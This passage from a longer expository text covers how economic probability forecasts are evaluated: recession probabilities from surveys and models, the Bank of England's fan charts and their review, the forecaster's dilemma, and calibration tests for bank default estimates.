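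The index predicted turning points poorly. The two economists had used its final figures, which include later revisions, so a forecaster working month by month could hardly expect to do better. They confirmed this in 1991 with more than 70,000 preliminary, revised and final values of the index. In a related test, adding the index as it stood at the time did not improve forecasts of industrial production based on past production. The index's compilers had also periodically changed its components and weights, which can make an index look better in hindsight than it was in use.

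From May 1989 James Stock and Mark Watson published a monthly index of the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (1993), they defined a recession as a pattern, such as six consecutive months of growth below a threshold. They then simulated the economy's path at least 2,000 times and counted how often the pattern appeared, much as a meteorologist counts the runs of an ensemble.

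Stock and Watson's growth forecasts did well until September 1990, with errors half as large as the model's errors on the data used to build it. But the index failed to predict the sharp decline that began in October. Stock and Watson blamed their choice of indicators. Of the 45 they examined, only a few had signalled the decline, including building permits, oil prices and share prices, and they admitted that it was difficult to know beforehand which ones to rely on. A single recession was not enough to show whether the model was flawed or had failed by chance.

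### The professionals' survey

Each quarter since 1968, economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have estimated the probability that inflation-adjusted US output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run the survey since 1990. *The New York Times* columnist David Leonhardt named the probability for the next quarter the "Anxious Index".

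Lahiri and Wang's *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* evaluates the panel's average probabilities from late 1968 to mid-2004, using about 140 pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each horizon. Output fell in 20 of the quarters, or 14%, and these formed only six separate episodes. The table gives resolution and the reliability penalty from Murphy's decomposition as percentages of the score that a constant forecast of 14% would have received.

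| Forecast for | Brier score | Skill | Resolution | Reliability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.077 | 0.36 | 47% | 12% |
| 1 quarter ahead | 0.098 | 0.19 | 25% | 9% |
| 2 quarters ahead | 0.103 | 0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| 3 quarters ahead | 0.124 | −0.002 | 6% | 5% |
| 4 quarters ahead | 0.127 | −0.05 | 8% | 13% |

The paper's Brier scores for forecasts two and three quarters ahead do not match the skill scores beside them. Recalculating the Brier scores from its other figures gives about 0.113 and 0.120, which do match.

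The five Brier scores look less good beside the 0.120 that a constant forecast of 14% would have scored. For the current quarter, the panel's skill was close to that of Philadelphia's rain forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead (39%), although the economists answered after a month of the quarter had passed. Their forecasts for three quarters ahead had no skill. The constant forecast is a little harsh as a baseline, since nobody knew in 1968 that output would fall in 14% of quarters. When Lahiri and Wang used the previous quarter's outcome as the baseline instead, the panel's skill was significantly higher.

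The panel nevertheless passed a test of calibration at every horizon. The test, devised by Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Philip Dawid, sorts the forecasts into groups and compares the number of falls in output in each group with the number expected. In a group of ten forecasts near 55%, for example, the expected number is 5.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so anything from three to eight falls is unremarkable. The analyst divides each group's error by its standard deviation, then squares and adds the results. The total was lowest, and so apparently best, for the forecasts four quarters ahead, which had the worst skill. Those forecasts never exceeded 40%, so they filled fewer groups and added fewer terms to the total.

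Galbraith and van Norden, by contrast, found strong evidence that the survey's forecasts were miscalibrated. They fitted a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast. If the forecasts are reliable, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero. Their test also allows for correlation between errors in neighbouring quarters. One study used the panel's mean forecast and the other its median, but Lahiri and Wang's own figures suggest why fitting a line can reveal more than grouping the forecasts. Four quarters ahead, the average forecast was 18% both for quarters when output fell and for quarters when it did not. The slope must therefore have been close to zero, so output was hardly more likely to fall when the forecast was 25% than when it was 15%.

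### What the forecasters responded to

The psychologist J. Frank Yates proposed another way to divide the Brier score, which starts by separating the forecasts according to what happened. For the current quarter, the panel's average forecast was 56% when output fell and 14% when it did not. If *d* is the difference between these averages and *ō* is the overall frequency of the event, then

Brier score = *ō*(1 − *ō*) + bias² + *d*²*ō*(1 − *ō*) + excess variance − 2*dō*(1 − *ō*)

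The bias is the average forecast minus the observed frequency of recession. The third term is the minimum variance needed for the average forecasts to differ by *d* between quarters with and without a recession. The excess variance is the remaining variation in the forecasts, among quarters with the same outcome. The last term improves the score when the forecasts distinguish recession quarters from the others.

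For the current quarter, *d* is 0.42, and the terms are 0.120 + 0.003 + 0.021 + 0.033 − 0.101, or about 0.077. The reward shrinks quickly at longer horizons, as the averages draw together:

| Forecast for | Average when output fell | Average otherwise | Excess share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 56% | 14% | 61% |
| 1 quarter ahead | 38% | 16% | 77% |
| 2 quarters ahead | 26% | 17% | 91% |
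| 3 quarters ahead | 19% | 17% | 97% |
| 4 quarters ahead | 18% | 18% | 100% |

Most of the large excess reflects how hard it is to predict the economy, and little of it is variation that the panel could have avoided. Lahiri and Wang instead read it as a sign that the economists were responding to information unrelated to falls in output, and thought the short-range forecasts could improve if they stopped. But the excess is measured against perfect foresight, so even a perfectly reliable forecaster has an excess share equal to 1 minus the skill score. The invented graded forecaster, who gave accurate probabilities of 10%, 30% and 70% for rain, has a share of 66%. A perfectly reliable forecaster with the panel's skill of 0.36 for the current quarter would have a share of 64%, slightly more than the panel had.

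### Too few recessions

A reliability diagram needs enough forecasts at each probability, and the survey has very few high ones. In ten of the 20 quarters when output fell, the panel's forecasts for the current quarter were no higher than 50%. They were also below 50% in more than 90% of the other quarters. That leaves at most 22 forecasts above 50% in more than 35 years, or about four for each step of 10%. If a perfectly reliable forecaster made four forecasts of 75%, the observed frequency would still typically differ from 75% by 22 percentage points. By comparison, Philadelphia's rain forecasters issued 187 forecasts of 60% or more in two years. The economists' high forecasts also come in runs, several from the same slump, so they provide even less evidence than their number suggests.

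Galbraith and van Norden replaced the bins with a smooth curve. To estimate how often output falls after a forecast of 60%, they averaged the outcomes of all the forecasts, giving the most weight to those nearest 60%. This avoids arbitrary boundaries and uses the data more efficiently. But most forecasts lie near the middle of the range, and Galbraith and van Norden found that the margin of error was still wide elsewhere. They therefore relied on the straight-line test of the whole record, which could miss a fault that bends the curve without tilting it.

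Pooling data from several countries would provide more recessions, but many countries have them at the same time, as in 2008 and 2020. If the outcomes in 20 countries have an average correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information about an overall frequency as the outcomes in two independent countries would. Pooling can also hide errors that go in opposite directions in different countries, just as combining winter and summer can hide faults in a rain forecast.

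Lahiri and Wang preferred the relative operating characteristic (ROC), which depends only on how the forecasts are ranked and so avoids the empty bins. To catch 90% of the falls in output, a user of the current-quarter forecasts would have to act whenever the forecast probability was 25% or more, and would raise a false alarm in 16% of the other quarters. The false alarm rate rises to 19% one quarter ahead, 64% two quarters ahead and 91% four quarters ahead. Lahiri and Wang concluded that two quarters was about the limit for useful forecasts of falling output.

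The curve still depends on the same 20 quarters, so one more slump could move it noticeably. A low false alarm rate can also be misleading when the event is rare. False alarms in 16% of the quarters without a fall amount to about 20, compared with 18 correct alarms, so more than half of the alarms from even the best of these forecasts would be false. Finley's false tornado alarms likewise did little to lower his score on Peirce's measure.

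### Is one forecaster better than another?

A forecaster with the better average score may only have been lucky. Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for this in 1995, at a time when most economists simply compared average errors. For each occasion the analyst subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's. If *D* is the average difference over *T* occasions, the test statistic is

*D*/√(*V*/*T*)

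When there is no real difference, it should lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of large samples. If the differences are independent, *V* is their variance.

Overlapping forecasts are not independent. Someone who forecasts a year ahead every quarter will have made four forecasts before the first sign of an unexpected slump, and all four may fail for the same reason. Diebold and Mariano therefore add to *V* twice the covariance between each difference and the next, and do the same for differences further apart whose forecasts still overlap.

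Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score over 140 quarters is 0.015 better than another's, and the quarterly differences have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the differences are treated as independent, the test statistic is 2.2, which suggests that this forecaster is better. But if the correlation between differences is 0.75 one quarter apart, 0.5 two quarters apart and 0.25 three quarters apart, *V* is four times as large and the statistic falls to 1.1, which could easily be luck.

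The Diebold–Mariano test works for almost any score. According to *Comparing Probability Forecasts in Markov Regime Switching Business Cycle Models*, economists usually judge models in which the economy switches between expansion and recession by their quadratic probability score (QPS), and the test can compare the scores of two such models. The test cannot show whether the better forecaster is more reliable or has more resolution, but *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) provides a separate test for each quality. In one-year forecasts of US inflation, surveys of professionals and consumers were about equally well calibrated, but the consumers showed no statistically detectable ability to tell high inflation from low.

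The professionals' weakness at long range is harder to excuse because a simple public indicator, the yield curve, did better. The curve compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Long-term rates are usually higher, and many economists treat an inverted curve, with short-term rates higher, as a warning of recession. In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams compared the survey with a model that used only the gap between the two rates. They found that the professionals had essentially no ability to predict recessions a few quarters ahead, while the yield curve contained useful information at that range. Rudebusch and Williams concluded that the professionals, who could see the same interest rates every day, had given them too little weight.

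### Recent models and the recession that did not come

Newer models use many more series. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, started with 122 monthly series and reduced each to a warning signal, which is 1 when the series is unusually weak by its own past standards and 0 otherwise. They fitted their models to data from 1960 to 1989, then forecast every month from 1990 to 2024, refitting each time. Some of their Brier scores are:

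| Model | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the original series | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Regression on the warning signals | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Decision trees on eight combinations of the signals | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.086 |

The warning signals improved the regression at every range. Billakanti and Shin's useful upper limit of 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, is too easy a standard for a rare event. Only 36 of the 420 months were in recession, so a constant forecast of 8.6% would have scored 0.078, better than any of these models 12 months ahead. The 8.6% figure was known only in hindsight, but a constant forecast of 16%, roughly the share of recession months from 1960 to 1989, would still have scored 0.084.

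The models' forecasts did contain some information a year ahead. Billakanti and Shin also measured precision, the share of alarms that prove correct, at every hit rate. They prefer this to the ROC because it penalises false alarms more heavily when the event is rare. The regression on warning signals had an average precision of about 0.40 at 12 months, compared with 0.086 for guessing. It could therefore rank months by risk better than chance, but its probabilities were too inaccurate to beat a constant forecast. The evidence is also limited, because the 36 recession months in the 420-month sample came from only four recessions, and half of those months came from the recession that began at the end of 2007.

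*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) derives a probability from the lack of data on recessions. Suppose an indicator based on unemployment has risen as high as 0.3 without a recession following, and has passed 0.5 in every recession. The true threshold for a recession must then lie between 0.3 and 0.5. If every value in that range is equally likely, a reading of 0.4 gives a 50% probability that a recession has begun. The paper calls such a probability "a byproduct of our ignorance". Unlike a 50% chance of rain, it is not based on how often the event followed similar readings, and checking it that way would require many more recessions.

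The recession that many economists expected in 2023 shows that one outcome can be weak evidence for preferring one forecaster to another. In October 2022 a Bloomberg Economics model put the chance of a US recession within a year at 100%. Late that year the Philadelphia survey's panel put the chance of a fall in output in the first quarter of 2023 at nearly half. Output grew in every quarter of 2023, and no recession had begun by the end of 2024. The forecast of 100% was wrong, so its logarithmic score is infinite. But growth in that first quarter was only about 1.6 times as probable under a constant 14% forecast of a fall as under the panel's forecast.

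The yield curve was also inverted for most of 2023 and 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the curve to estimate the probability of recession, and its estimate peaked at about 70% in 2023. No recession followed, but one miss at that probability is not enough to show whether the yield curve has lost its value as a warning.

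## Checking central banks' inflation and growth forecasts

A central bank with an inflation target needs to know how likely inflation is to miss the target by a little or a lot in either direction. It therefore needs a density forecast, which gives a full probability distribution for a quantity, rather than the single probability that is enough for a recession forecast. The Bank of England has published density forecasts for inflation as fan charts since 1996, and economists have checked them several times.

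### How the Bank draws a fan chart

From February 1993, the Bank's quarterly *Inflation Report* showed its inflation forecast as a line inside a shaded band. The band extended one average forecast error above and below the line, so inflation should have ended up inside it a little more than half the time. Britton, Fisher and Whitley explain in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers often mistook the band's edges for upper and lower limits and gave too much importance to small changes in the line.

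The fan chart replaced this band in February 1996. For each future quarter it shows a distribution called a two-piece normal, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at the most likely value, the mode. If the left half has standard deviation σ₁ and the right half σ₂, then

chance of an outcome below the mode = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)

mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

Suppose the mode is 2.5%, σ₁ is 1 percentage point and σ₂ is 1.5. Inflation then has a 40% chance of being below 2.5%, and the mean forecast is 2.9%. Inflation has a 19% chance of being above 4% but only a 5% chance of being below 1%, which is equally far from the mode.

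Since 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates, has been responsible for these choices. In the procedure Britton and colleagues describe, the MPC first agreed the most likely path for the economy. It then set the width, starting from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years and adjusting up or down if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past.

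To set the skew, the MPC considered how its main assumptions might be wrong. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and paid windfalls to their members. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought they were more likely to exceed this amount than to fall short of it. Staff estimated the effect of each risk on inflation and multiplied it by a probability that the MPC chose. If one risk has a 25% probability and would add 1 percentage point to inflation, and another has a 20% probability and would subtract half a point, the mean should be 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 points above the mode.

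The darkest band of the chart contains the mode and has a 10% chance of containing inflation. Each pair of lighter bands adds another 10%, until the whole fan covers 90%. Inflation should therefore fall outside the fan about one time in ten.

According to the Bank of England, its first fan chart appeared in February 1996, and a chart for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) followed in November 1997. Some later accounts give earlier dates. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* (Galbraith and van Norden, 2009) dates the charts from 1993, probably because the Bank's published forecast parameters go back that far. Others give 1992, the year the UK adopted an inflation target.

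### Where the outcome falls

Meteorologists check an ensemble with a rank histogram, which counts where the observation falls among the runs. A density forecast has no runs, but an economist can calculate how much of its probability was at or below the outcome. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT:

PIT = *F*(*y*)

Here *F* is the forecast's cumulative distribution and *y* is the outcome. In the example above, if inflation turns out to be 4%, the PIT is 0.81, because the forecast gave a 19% chance to anything higher. If the forecasts are calibrated, one outcome in ten should fall in each tenth of its forecast distribution, so over many forecasts the PITs should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

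The PIT histogram and the rank histogram are versions of the same check. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, nine values, from 0.72% to 3.28%, divide it into ten equally likely parts. These nine values can be treated as the runs of an ensemble. Inflation of 2.6% is above seven of the runs and below two, so it falls in the eighth of the ten slots. Its PIT is 0.73, which belongs in the eighth of ten bars. The runs of a real ensemble are scattered at random, but if the ensemble is calibrated, the outcome still has a one-in-ten chance of falling in each slot.

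The shapes therefore have the same meanings. If the forecaster states a standard deviation twice as large as it should be, the histogram will be dome-shaped, with about 1% of the outcomes in the two outer bars and 39% in the two middle bars, instead of 20% in each pair.

Philip Dawid, who gave the definition of a well-calibrated forecaster, described this use of the PIT in 1984. Francis Diebold, Todd Gunther and Anthony Tay brought it to economists' attention in 1998. They recommended looking at the histogram as well as testing it, because its shape can show what is wrong with the forecasts. They also pointed out that if forecasts one period ahead are correct, each PIT should be independent of the ones before. Forecasts that are too low for two years and then too high for two years might produce a flat histogram, but the long runs of high and then low PITs would show that the forecasts respond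 too slowly.

Fan charts extend up to two years ahead, so successive forecasts cover overlapping periods, as quarterly recession forecasts do. Even perfect fan charts would therefore produce runs of similar PIT values.

### Too wide, then too narrow

Wallis (2003), in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, was the first to evaluate the Bank of England's fan charts. The chi-squared test sorts the outcomes into classes and compares the number in each with the number the forecasts imply. Wallis found that forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but those for a year ahead were less so. The fans widened too quickly, and the Bank had worried too much about high inflation. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, extended the data to the end of 2003 and found that the central forecasts were unbiased,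 but the distributions substantially overstated the uncertainty. The same was true of the inflation forecasts from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, which had begun publishing probabilities in the same month as the Bank.

The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, from autumn 2005, counted how often outcomes fell in the charts' central bands. Its inflation figures are for RPIX, the retail price index without mortgage interest payments, which was the target measure until the end of 2003.

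| Forecast | Number | In the central 30% | In the central 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, 2 years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
| Growth, 1 year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| Growth, 2 years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

The two-year inflation forecasts look much too wide, since 18 of the 22 outcomes fell within the central 50% bands, which should have held 11. If the forecasts were independent, 18 or more outcomes would fall there by chance only about once in 460 times. But the 22 forecasts include at most three that do not overlap, and three independent outcomes would all fall in the central bands one time in eight, which is hardly evidence of a fault. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two calculations. The Bank's formal tests, one of which made a rough allowance for the overlap, found some evidence that the longer-range fans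 were wrong.

The short-range growth forecasts had the opposite fault. For the current quarter, 12 of 29 outcomes were above the 98th percentile of the forecast, where fewer than one would be expected. This was mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures, so a forecaster could predict the first published figure well and still miss the revised one. The Bank responded by widening the short-range growth fans.

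The Bank was less willing to accept that its inflation fans should have been narrower. They had already narrowed by almost half since 1998, as the volatile early 1990s dropped out of the ten-year record of forecast errors. It also argued that a risk can be real even if it does not materialise. Inflation might have been stable only because people expected it to stay near the target, and those expectations could change.

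The financial crisis gave this argument some support. According to Galbraith and van Norden, the Bank acknowledged in August 2009 that its early 2008 forecasts had not given significant probability to the growth and inflation that occurred over the following year. The Bank then widened the growth fans and skewed them downwards. The charts had looked too cautious after a few calm years, until one bad year made them look too confident. A quarterly record of that length is too short to show how wide a two-year fan should be.

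### How far ahead the forecasts were informative

A PIT histogram, like a rank histogram, can be flat even when the forecasts are uninformative. Galbraith and van Norden therefore used each fan chart to calculate the probability that inflation would be no higher than its target and the probability that growth would be below 2.5%. They adopted Murphy and Winkler's notation and split the Brier score into Murphy's components.

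The table shows their results for forecasts made assuming interest rates would follow market expectations. Resolution is shown as a percentage of its maximum possible value, and the calibration error is Murphy's reliability term.

| Quarters ahead | Inflation: resolution | Inflation: calibration error | Growth: resolution | Growth: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 0.009 | 5% | 0.127 |
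| 1 | 63% | 0.012 | 9% | 0.088 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.014 | 11% | 0.085 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.014 | 19% | 0.127 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.018 | 12% | 0.106 |
| 8 | 13% | 0.008 | 2% | 0.026 |

Galbraith and van Norden concluded that the inflation forecasts were informative up to about a year ahead, while the growth forecasts were hardly informative beyond one quarter. The resolution of the inflation forecasts three quarters ahead was close to the 39% achieved by Philadelphia's rain forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead. The inflation forecasts' calibration errors were small, though statistically significant at short range.

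Some of the skill at short range came from figures that were already known. The Bank forecasts inflation over four quarters, so when it forecasts the current quarter's figure, it already knows three of the four quarterly changes. The same is true of growth, but the known growth figures can later be revised. Galbraith and van Norden compared the forecasts with growth figures as they stood in 2008, not as the Bank first saw them, which may explain why even the current-quarter growth forecasts did so badly.

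The growth forecasts were worse than their resolution alone suggests. The maximum possible resolution is at most 0.25, so a resolution of 5% of that maximum improves the Brier score by no more than 0.0125, while the calibration error worsens it by 0.127. At every range in the table, a constant forecast of the observed frequency would have scored better than the growth forecasts. The margin is uncertain because there were only about 40 growth forecasts even at the shortest range, and chance makes the calibration error look larger in small samples. The growth forecasts' calibration error was statistically significant only up to two quarters ahead.

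Checking forecasts at a single threshold uses only part of a fan chart. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extended Murphy's decomposition to other kinds of forecast and applied it to quantiles of the Bank's distributions. The 90% quantile is the value that inflation has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Its usual score is a penalty of 0.9 for each percentage point that inflation is above the forecast and 0.1 for each point below it. If the forecast quantile is 4%, the penalty is 0.9 when inflation is 5% and 0.2 when it is 2%. Twice the average of the corresponding penalties over all quantiles equals the CRPS.

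Pohle found that the forecasts had considerable resolution at short range for most quantiles, but that it declined towards zero further ahead, where miscalibration often increased. The forecasts were better for the lower part of the distribution than for the upper part. The inflation forecasts clearly beat simple statistical models, but a model that used only past growth sometimes beat the growth forecasts.

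*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compares the fan charts with a more elaborate alternative. The project team included staff of the Bank and King's College London. They used quantile regression, which fits a separate equation for each quantile, so a rise in oil prices can increase the chance of very high inflation by more than it changes the chance of very low inflation. They fitted a smooth distribution to the predicted quantiles and tested forecasts from 2004 to early 2025, which includes the financial crisis and the inflation of 2022.

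Over this longer period, the fan charts and the regressions for inflation both passed all three versions of a calibration test that covers every forecast horizon at once. For growth, the fan charts failed two versions and the regressions failed all three. Aikman and colleagues also compared logarithmic scores. By this measure, the fan charts were more accurate for inflation at nearly every horizon, even though the regressions used inflation expectations, the job market, financial conditions and oil prices. The results for growth were mixed. The regressions appeared better in the tails from one year ahead, but those differences, read as test statistics, were no larger than about 1.3, well within the range of chance.

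### The forecaster's dilemma

In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017), Sebastian Lerch and colleagues showed why the natural question after a crisis, who predicted it, is a poor way to choose a forecaster. If forecasts are judged only when a crisis happens, the best strategy is to predict one every time.

Suppose annual growth really does follow a bell curve centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so output falls in about one year in six. A careful forecaster states this distribution every year. A pessimist always states one with the same width but centred on −2%. Their scores, in percentage points, are:

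| Score (lower is better) | Careful | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in a year when output falls by 2% | 2.91 | 0.47 |
| Average CRPS over all years | 1.13 | 3.07 |
| Average CRPS for thresholds below zero only | 0.15 | 1.12 |

In the first row, the pessimist looks much better, even though the careful forecaster is exactly right. The CRPS is a proper score, but it stops being proper when the evaluator uses the outcomes to choose which forecasts to count. An honest forecaster faces a dilemma because a correct forecast of a small chance of disaster will look bad whenever disaster strikes.

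An evaluator may still have good reason to care most about slumps. The threshold-weighted CRPS, in the last row, is one way to emphasise them. It adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds below zero growth, but does so every year, including years of growth. In a year when output falls by 2%, the pessimist still scores better, with a penalty of 0.45 against the careful forecaster's 1.72. In a year of positive growth, the pessimist's penalty is 1.19 and the careful forecaster's is 0.01. Because the score also counts false alarms, it remains proper.

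The logarithmic score needs a different correction, because multiplying it by 1 when output falls and by 0 when it does not would again favour the pessimist. A proper version scores a year of positive growth by the total probability that the forecaster gave to positive growth. The careful forecaster gave it 84% and receives a penalty of 0.25 bits, while the pessimist gave it 16% and receives a penalty of 2.66 bits.

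Lerch and colleagues illustrated the dilemma and these remedies with forecasts of US output growth and inflation. Their argument also applies to Aikman and colleagues' comparison of fan charts with quantile regressions, which multiplied the difference between two logarithmic scores by a weight that emphasised the centre or the tails. If that weight depends on where the outcome falls, as it usually does in such tests, the tail results favour the forecast that puts more probability in the tails, even if it puts too much there. This is another reason not to conclude that the regressions were better at predicting slumps.

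Weighting also has a drawback, because it discards information from the rest of the distribution when extreme outcomes are already rare. If the aim is to decide which of two complete distributions is correct, the ordinary logarithmic score over all outcomes is the better choice, according to a classical theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. A weighted score is more useful when both forecasts are imperfect and the user cares mainly about one part of the range.

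### Whether to keep the chart

The inflation of 2021–22 led the Bank to commission a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but no more so than those of other central banks and UK forecasters. He recommended dropping the fan charts.

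Bernanke thought past errors were a defensible starting point for the width of the fan charts. He objected mainly to how the MPC then changed the width and skew, because the changes seemed to have little or no explicit basis in data and gave "a false sense of precision". The MPC also did not adjust the charts for different variables consistently, although a risk of higher inflation should usually affect the forecasts of growth and unemployment too. Consistent adjustments would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts as communication. He suggested publishing the record of past errors, a description of the risks in words, and scenarios of how the economy might develop under different assumptions.

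Scenarios also address a problem that fan charts do not solve, which is that the Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow market expectations and that the government will keep to its announced policies. In August 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession partly because it had to assume that the government would not help households with their energy bills, although most people expected it to. When such an assumption fails, a forecast can score poorly even if the Bank judged the economy correctly.

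The Bank said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. But in October 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep the charts "for now", basing them on past errors without adjustments by the MPC. The MPC would describe the balance of risks in words instead.

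The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) examined the accuracy, bias and efficiency of the Bank's forecasts. None of the alternatives it considered would have beaten those forecasts over the previous decade, though the Bank had predicted too much unemployment since 2015. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021, and the report attributes about half of that error to energy prices. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, and the Bank released the software for others to use. The tests of accuracy, bias and efficiency mainly concern the central forecast, so a bank could pass all three and still publish badly calibrated probabilities.

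Reuters (2026) reported that uncertainty over the Iran war led the Bank to publish three scenarios that April instead of a single forecast. In the least inflationary one, energy prices followed market expectations, households cut their spending sharply, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year.

The evidence on the old charts supports part of Bernanke's case. Wallis found that the Bank's early concern with upside risks was unjustified, and the growth fans have done poorly in most evaluations. The inflation fans have done better, beating both simple models and quantile regressions, but this may be due to the central forecast rather than the MPC's adjustments. Testing this would require scoring each published fan against one with the same centre and a width based only on past errors.

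The revised chart answers Bernanke's objection to unexplained judgement, but it cannot allow for a risk that did not appear in the recent past. In February 2003 the MPC temporarily widened its fans because of the threat of war in Iraq. Under the new method it would have had to describe that risk in words or in a scenario.

In *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Millard (2026) argues for using scenarios to show specific risks and fan charts to show general uncertainty. A scenario can explain why inflation might rise, which a fan chart cannot. But unless the scenario comes with a probability, nobody can check afterwards whether the Bank gave it the right weight. Three scenarios could also all leave out the same danger. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, July 2026) describes statistical tools that Bank staff use to check whether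 a set of scenarios captures the main risks. Aikman and colleagues had suggested density forecasts as the reference for such checks, so the Bank may still need a full distribution even if it stops publishing fan charts.

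## Credit ratings, market timing and trading losses

Commercial banks make far more forecasts than central banks do. A large commercial bank estimates the chance of default for thousands of borrowers and, every trading day, a loss that it should rarely exceed. Some investors make a simpler forecast, that the stock market will rise or fall. Bank supervisors knowingly borrowed the Brier score from meteorology to evaluate default forecasts. Finance developed its own tests for market timing and trading losses, and researchers later connected them with weather verification.

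### From a rating to a probability of default

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks. Its Basel II rules of June 2004 let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, use its own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital it must hold. The bank scores its borrowers, sorts them into grades, and assigns each grade a probability of default. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) describe three ways to estimate that probability. The bank can use the grade's past default rate, average the probabilities that a statistical model gives to the borrowers in the grade, or match the grade to a rating agency's grade and use the default rate the agency has recorded for it.

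What a grade means depends on how the bank assigns it. Some banks regrade borrowers as the economy changes, so the default rate within each grade should stay fairly steady. Others leave borrowers in the same grade through good and bad years, so the grade's default rate rises in every recession. For these banks, a year in which 3% of a "1%" grade defaults may be consistent with the rating system.

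Experts from supervisors in eleven countries wrote the studies, which are not official guidance. The studies separate a rating system's "discriminatory power" from its calibration, much as meteorologists separate resolution from reliability. They also state that the Brier score originated in weather forecasting. The studies show that the experts knew the method in 2005, but they do not show how many banks used it.

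### Why a score of 0.01 can be worthless

The experts' main warning about the Brier score concerned rare events. Suppose 1% of a bank's borrowers default each year. One rating system puts 80% of them in a grade with a 0.25% chance of default, 15% in a grade with 2% and 5% in a grade with 10%, and all three probabilities are correct. Its score is hardly different from the scores of forecasters who know nothing about individual borrowers:

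| Forecast | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.0100 | −1% |
| 1% for everyone | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.0100 | −1% |
| Three correct grades | 0.0094 | 5% |

A constant forecast of the default rate *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks towards zero as defaults become rarer. All four scores therefore look excellent beside the 0.090 of Philadelphia's rain forecasters, who had a skill of 39%. The experts concluded that the score is meaningful only in comparison with the constant forecast. Even then the differences are small. A bank that forecasts a default rate of 2% when the true rate is 1% expects twice as many defaults as it should, but its Brier score is only 0.0001 worse.

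The Basel Committee's experts preferred the area under the ROC curve, or the accuracy ratio, which is twice the area minus 1. These measures have convenient margins of error, whereas the experts knew of no suitable test for the Brier score. The three-grade system has an area of 0.83 and an accuracy ratio of 0.67, which is within the ratio's usual range of 0.5 to 0.8. But neither measure detects bias in the probabilities. A bank that halved every probability would hold too little capital and still have an accuracy ratio of 0.67. Its Brier skill would fall, but only from 4.7% to 3.3%.

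### Borrowers who default together

The simplest test of calibration counts defaults. Suppose a bank gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default. If that estimate is right and defaults are independent, ten borrowers should default on average, and the chance of 19 or more defaults is less than 1%. A supervisor could therefore question the bank's estimate if at least 19 borrowers default.

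Borrowers share an economy, however, so their defaults are not independent. The studies use a model in which a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. That value depends partly on a factor common to all borrowers and partly on luck of its own. The correlation between two borrowers' asset values measures how much the common factor matters. The number of defaults that should trigger a question then rises steeply:

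| Asset correlation | 1,000 borrowers | 10,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 125 |
| 5% | 35 | 322 |
| 10% | 49 | 470 |
| 20% | 77 | 755 |

With independent defaults, ten times as many borrowers would make the test much more sensitive, lowering the trigger from 1.9% of borrowers to 1.25%. With a correlation of 10%, the trigger falls only from 4.9% to 4.7%, because adding borrowers averages out their individual luck but not the state of the economy, which they all share in any given year.

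Allowing for correlation makes the test fair to banks but very weak. If the true chance of default were 2%, a bank that claimed 1% for its 1,000 borrowers would reach the trigger of 49 defaults in only about 6% of years. More years of data would help, but Basel II required only five, and the experts wrote that bankers regarded ten as a long series. They concluded that no really powerful test of calibration existed, and that correlation might make one impossible. They suggested using the simple count as an early warning to prompt closer inspection of the rating system.

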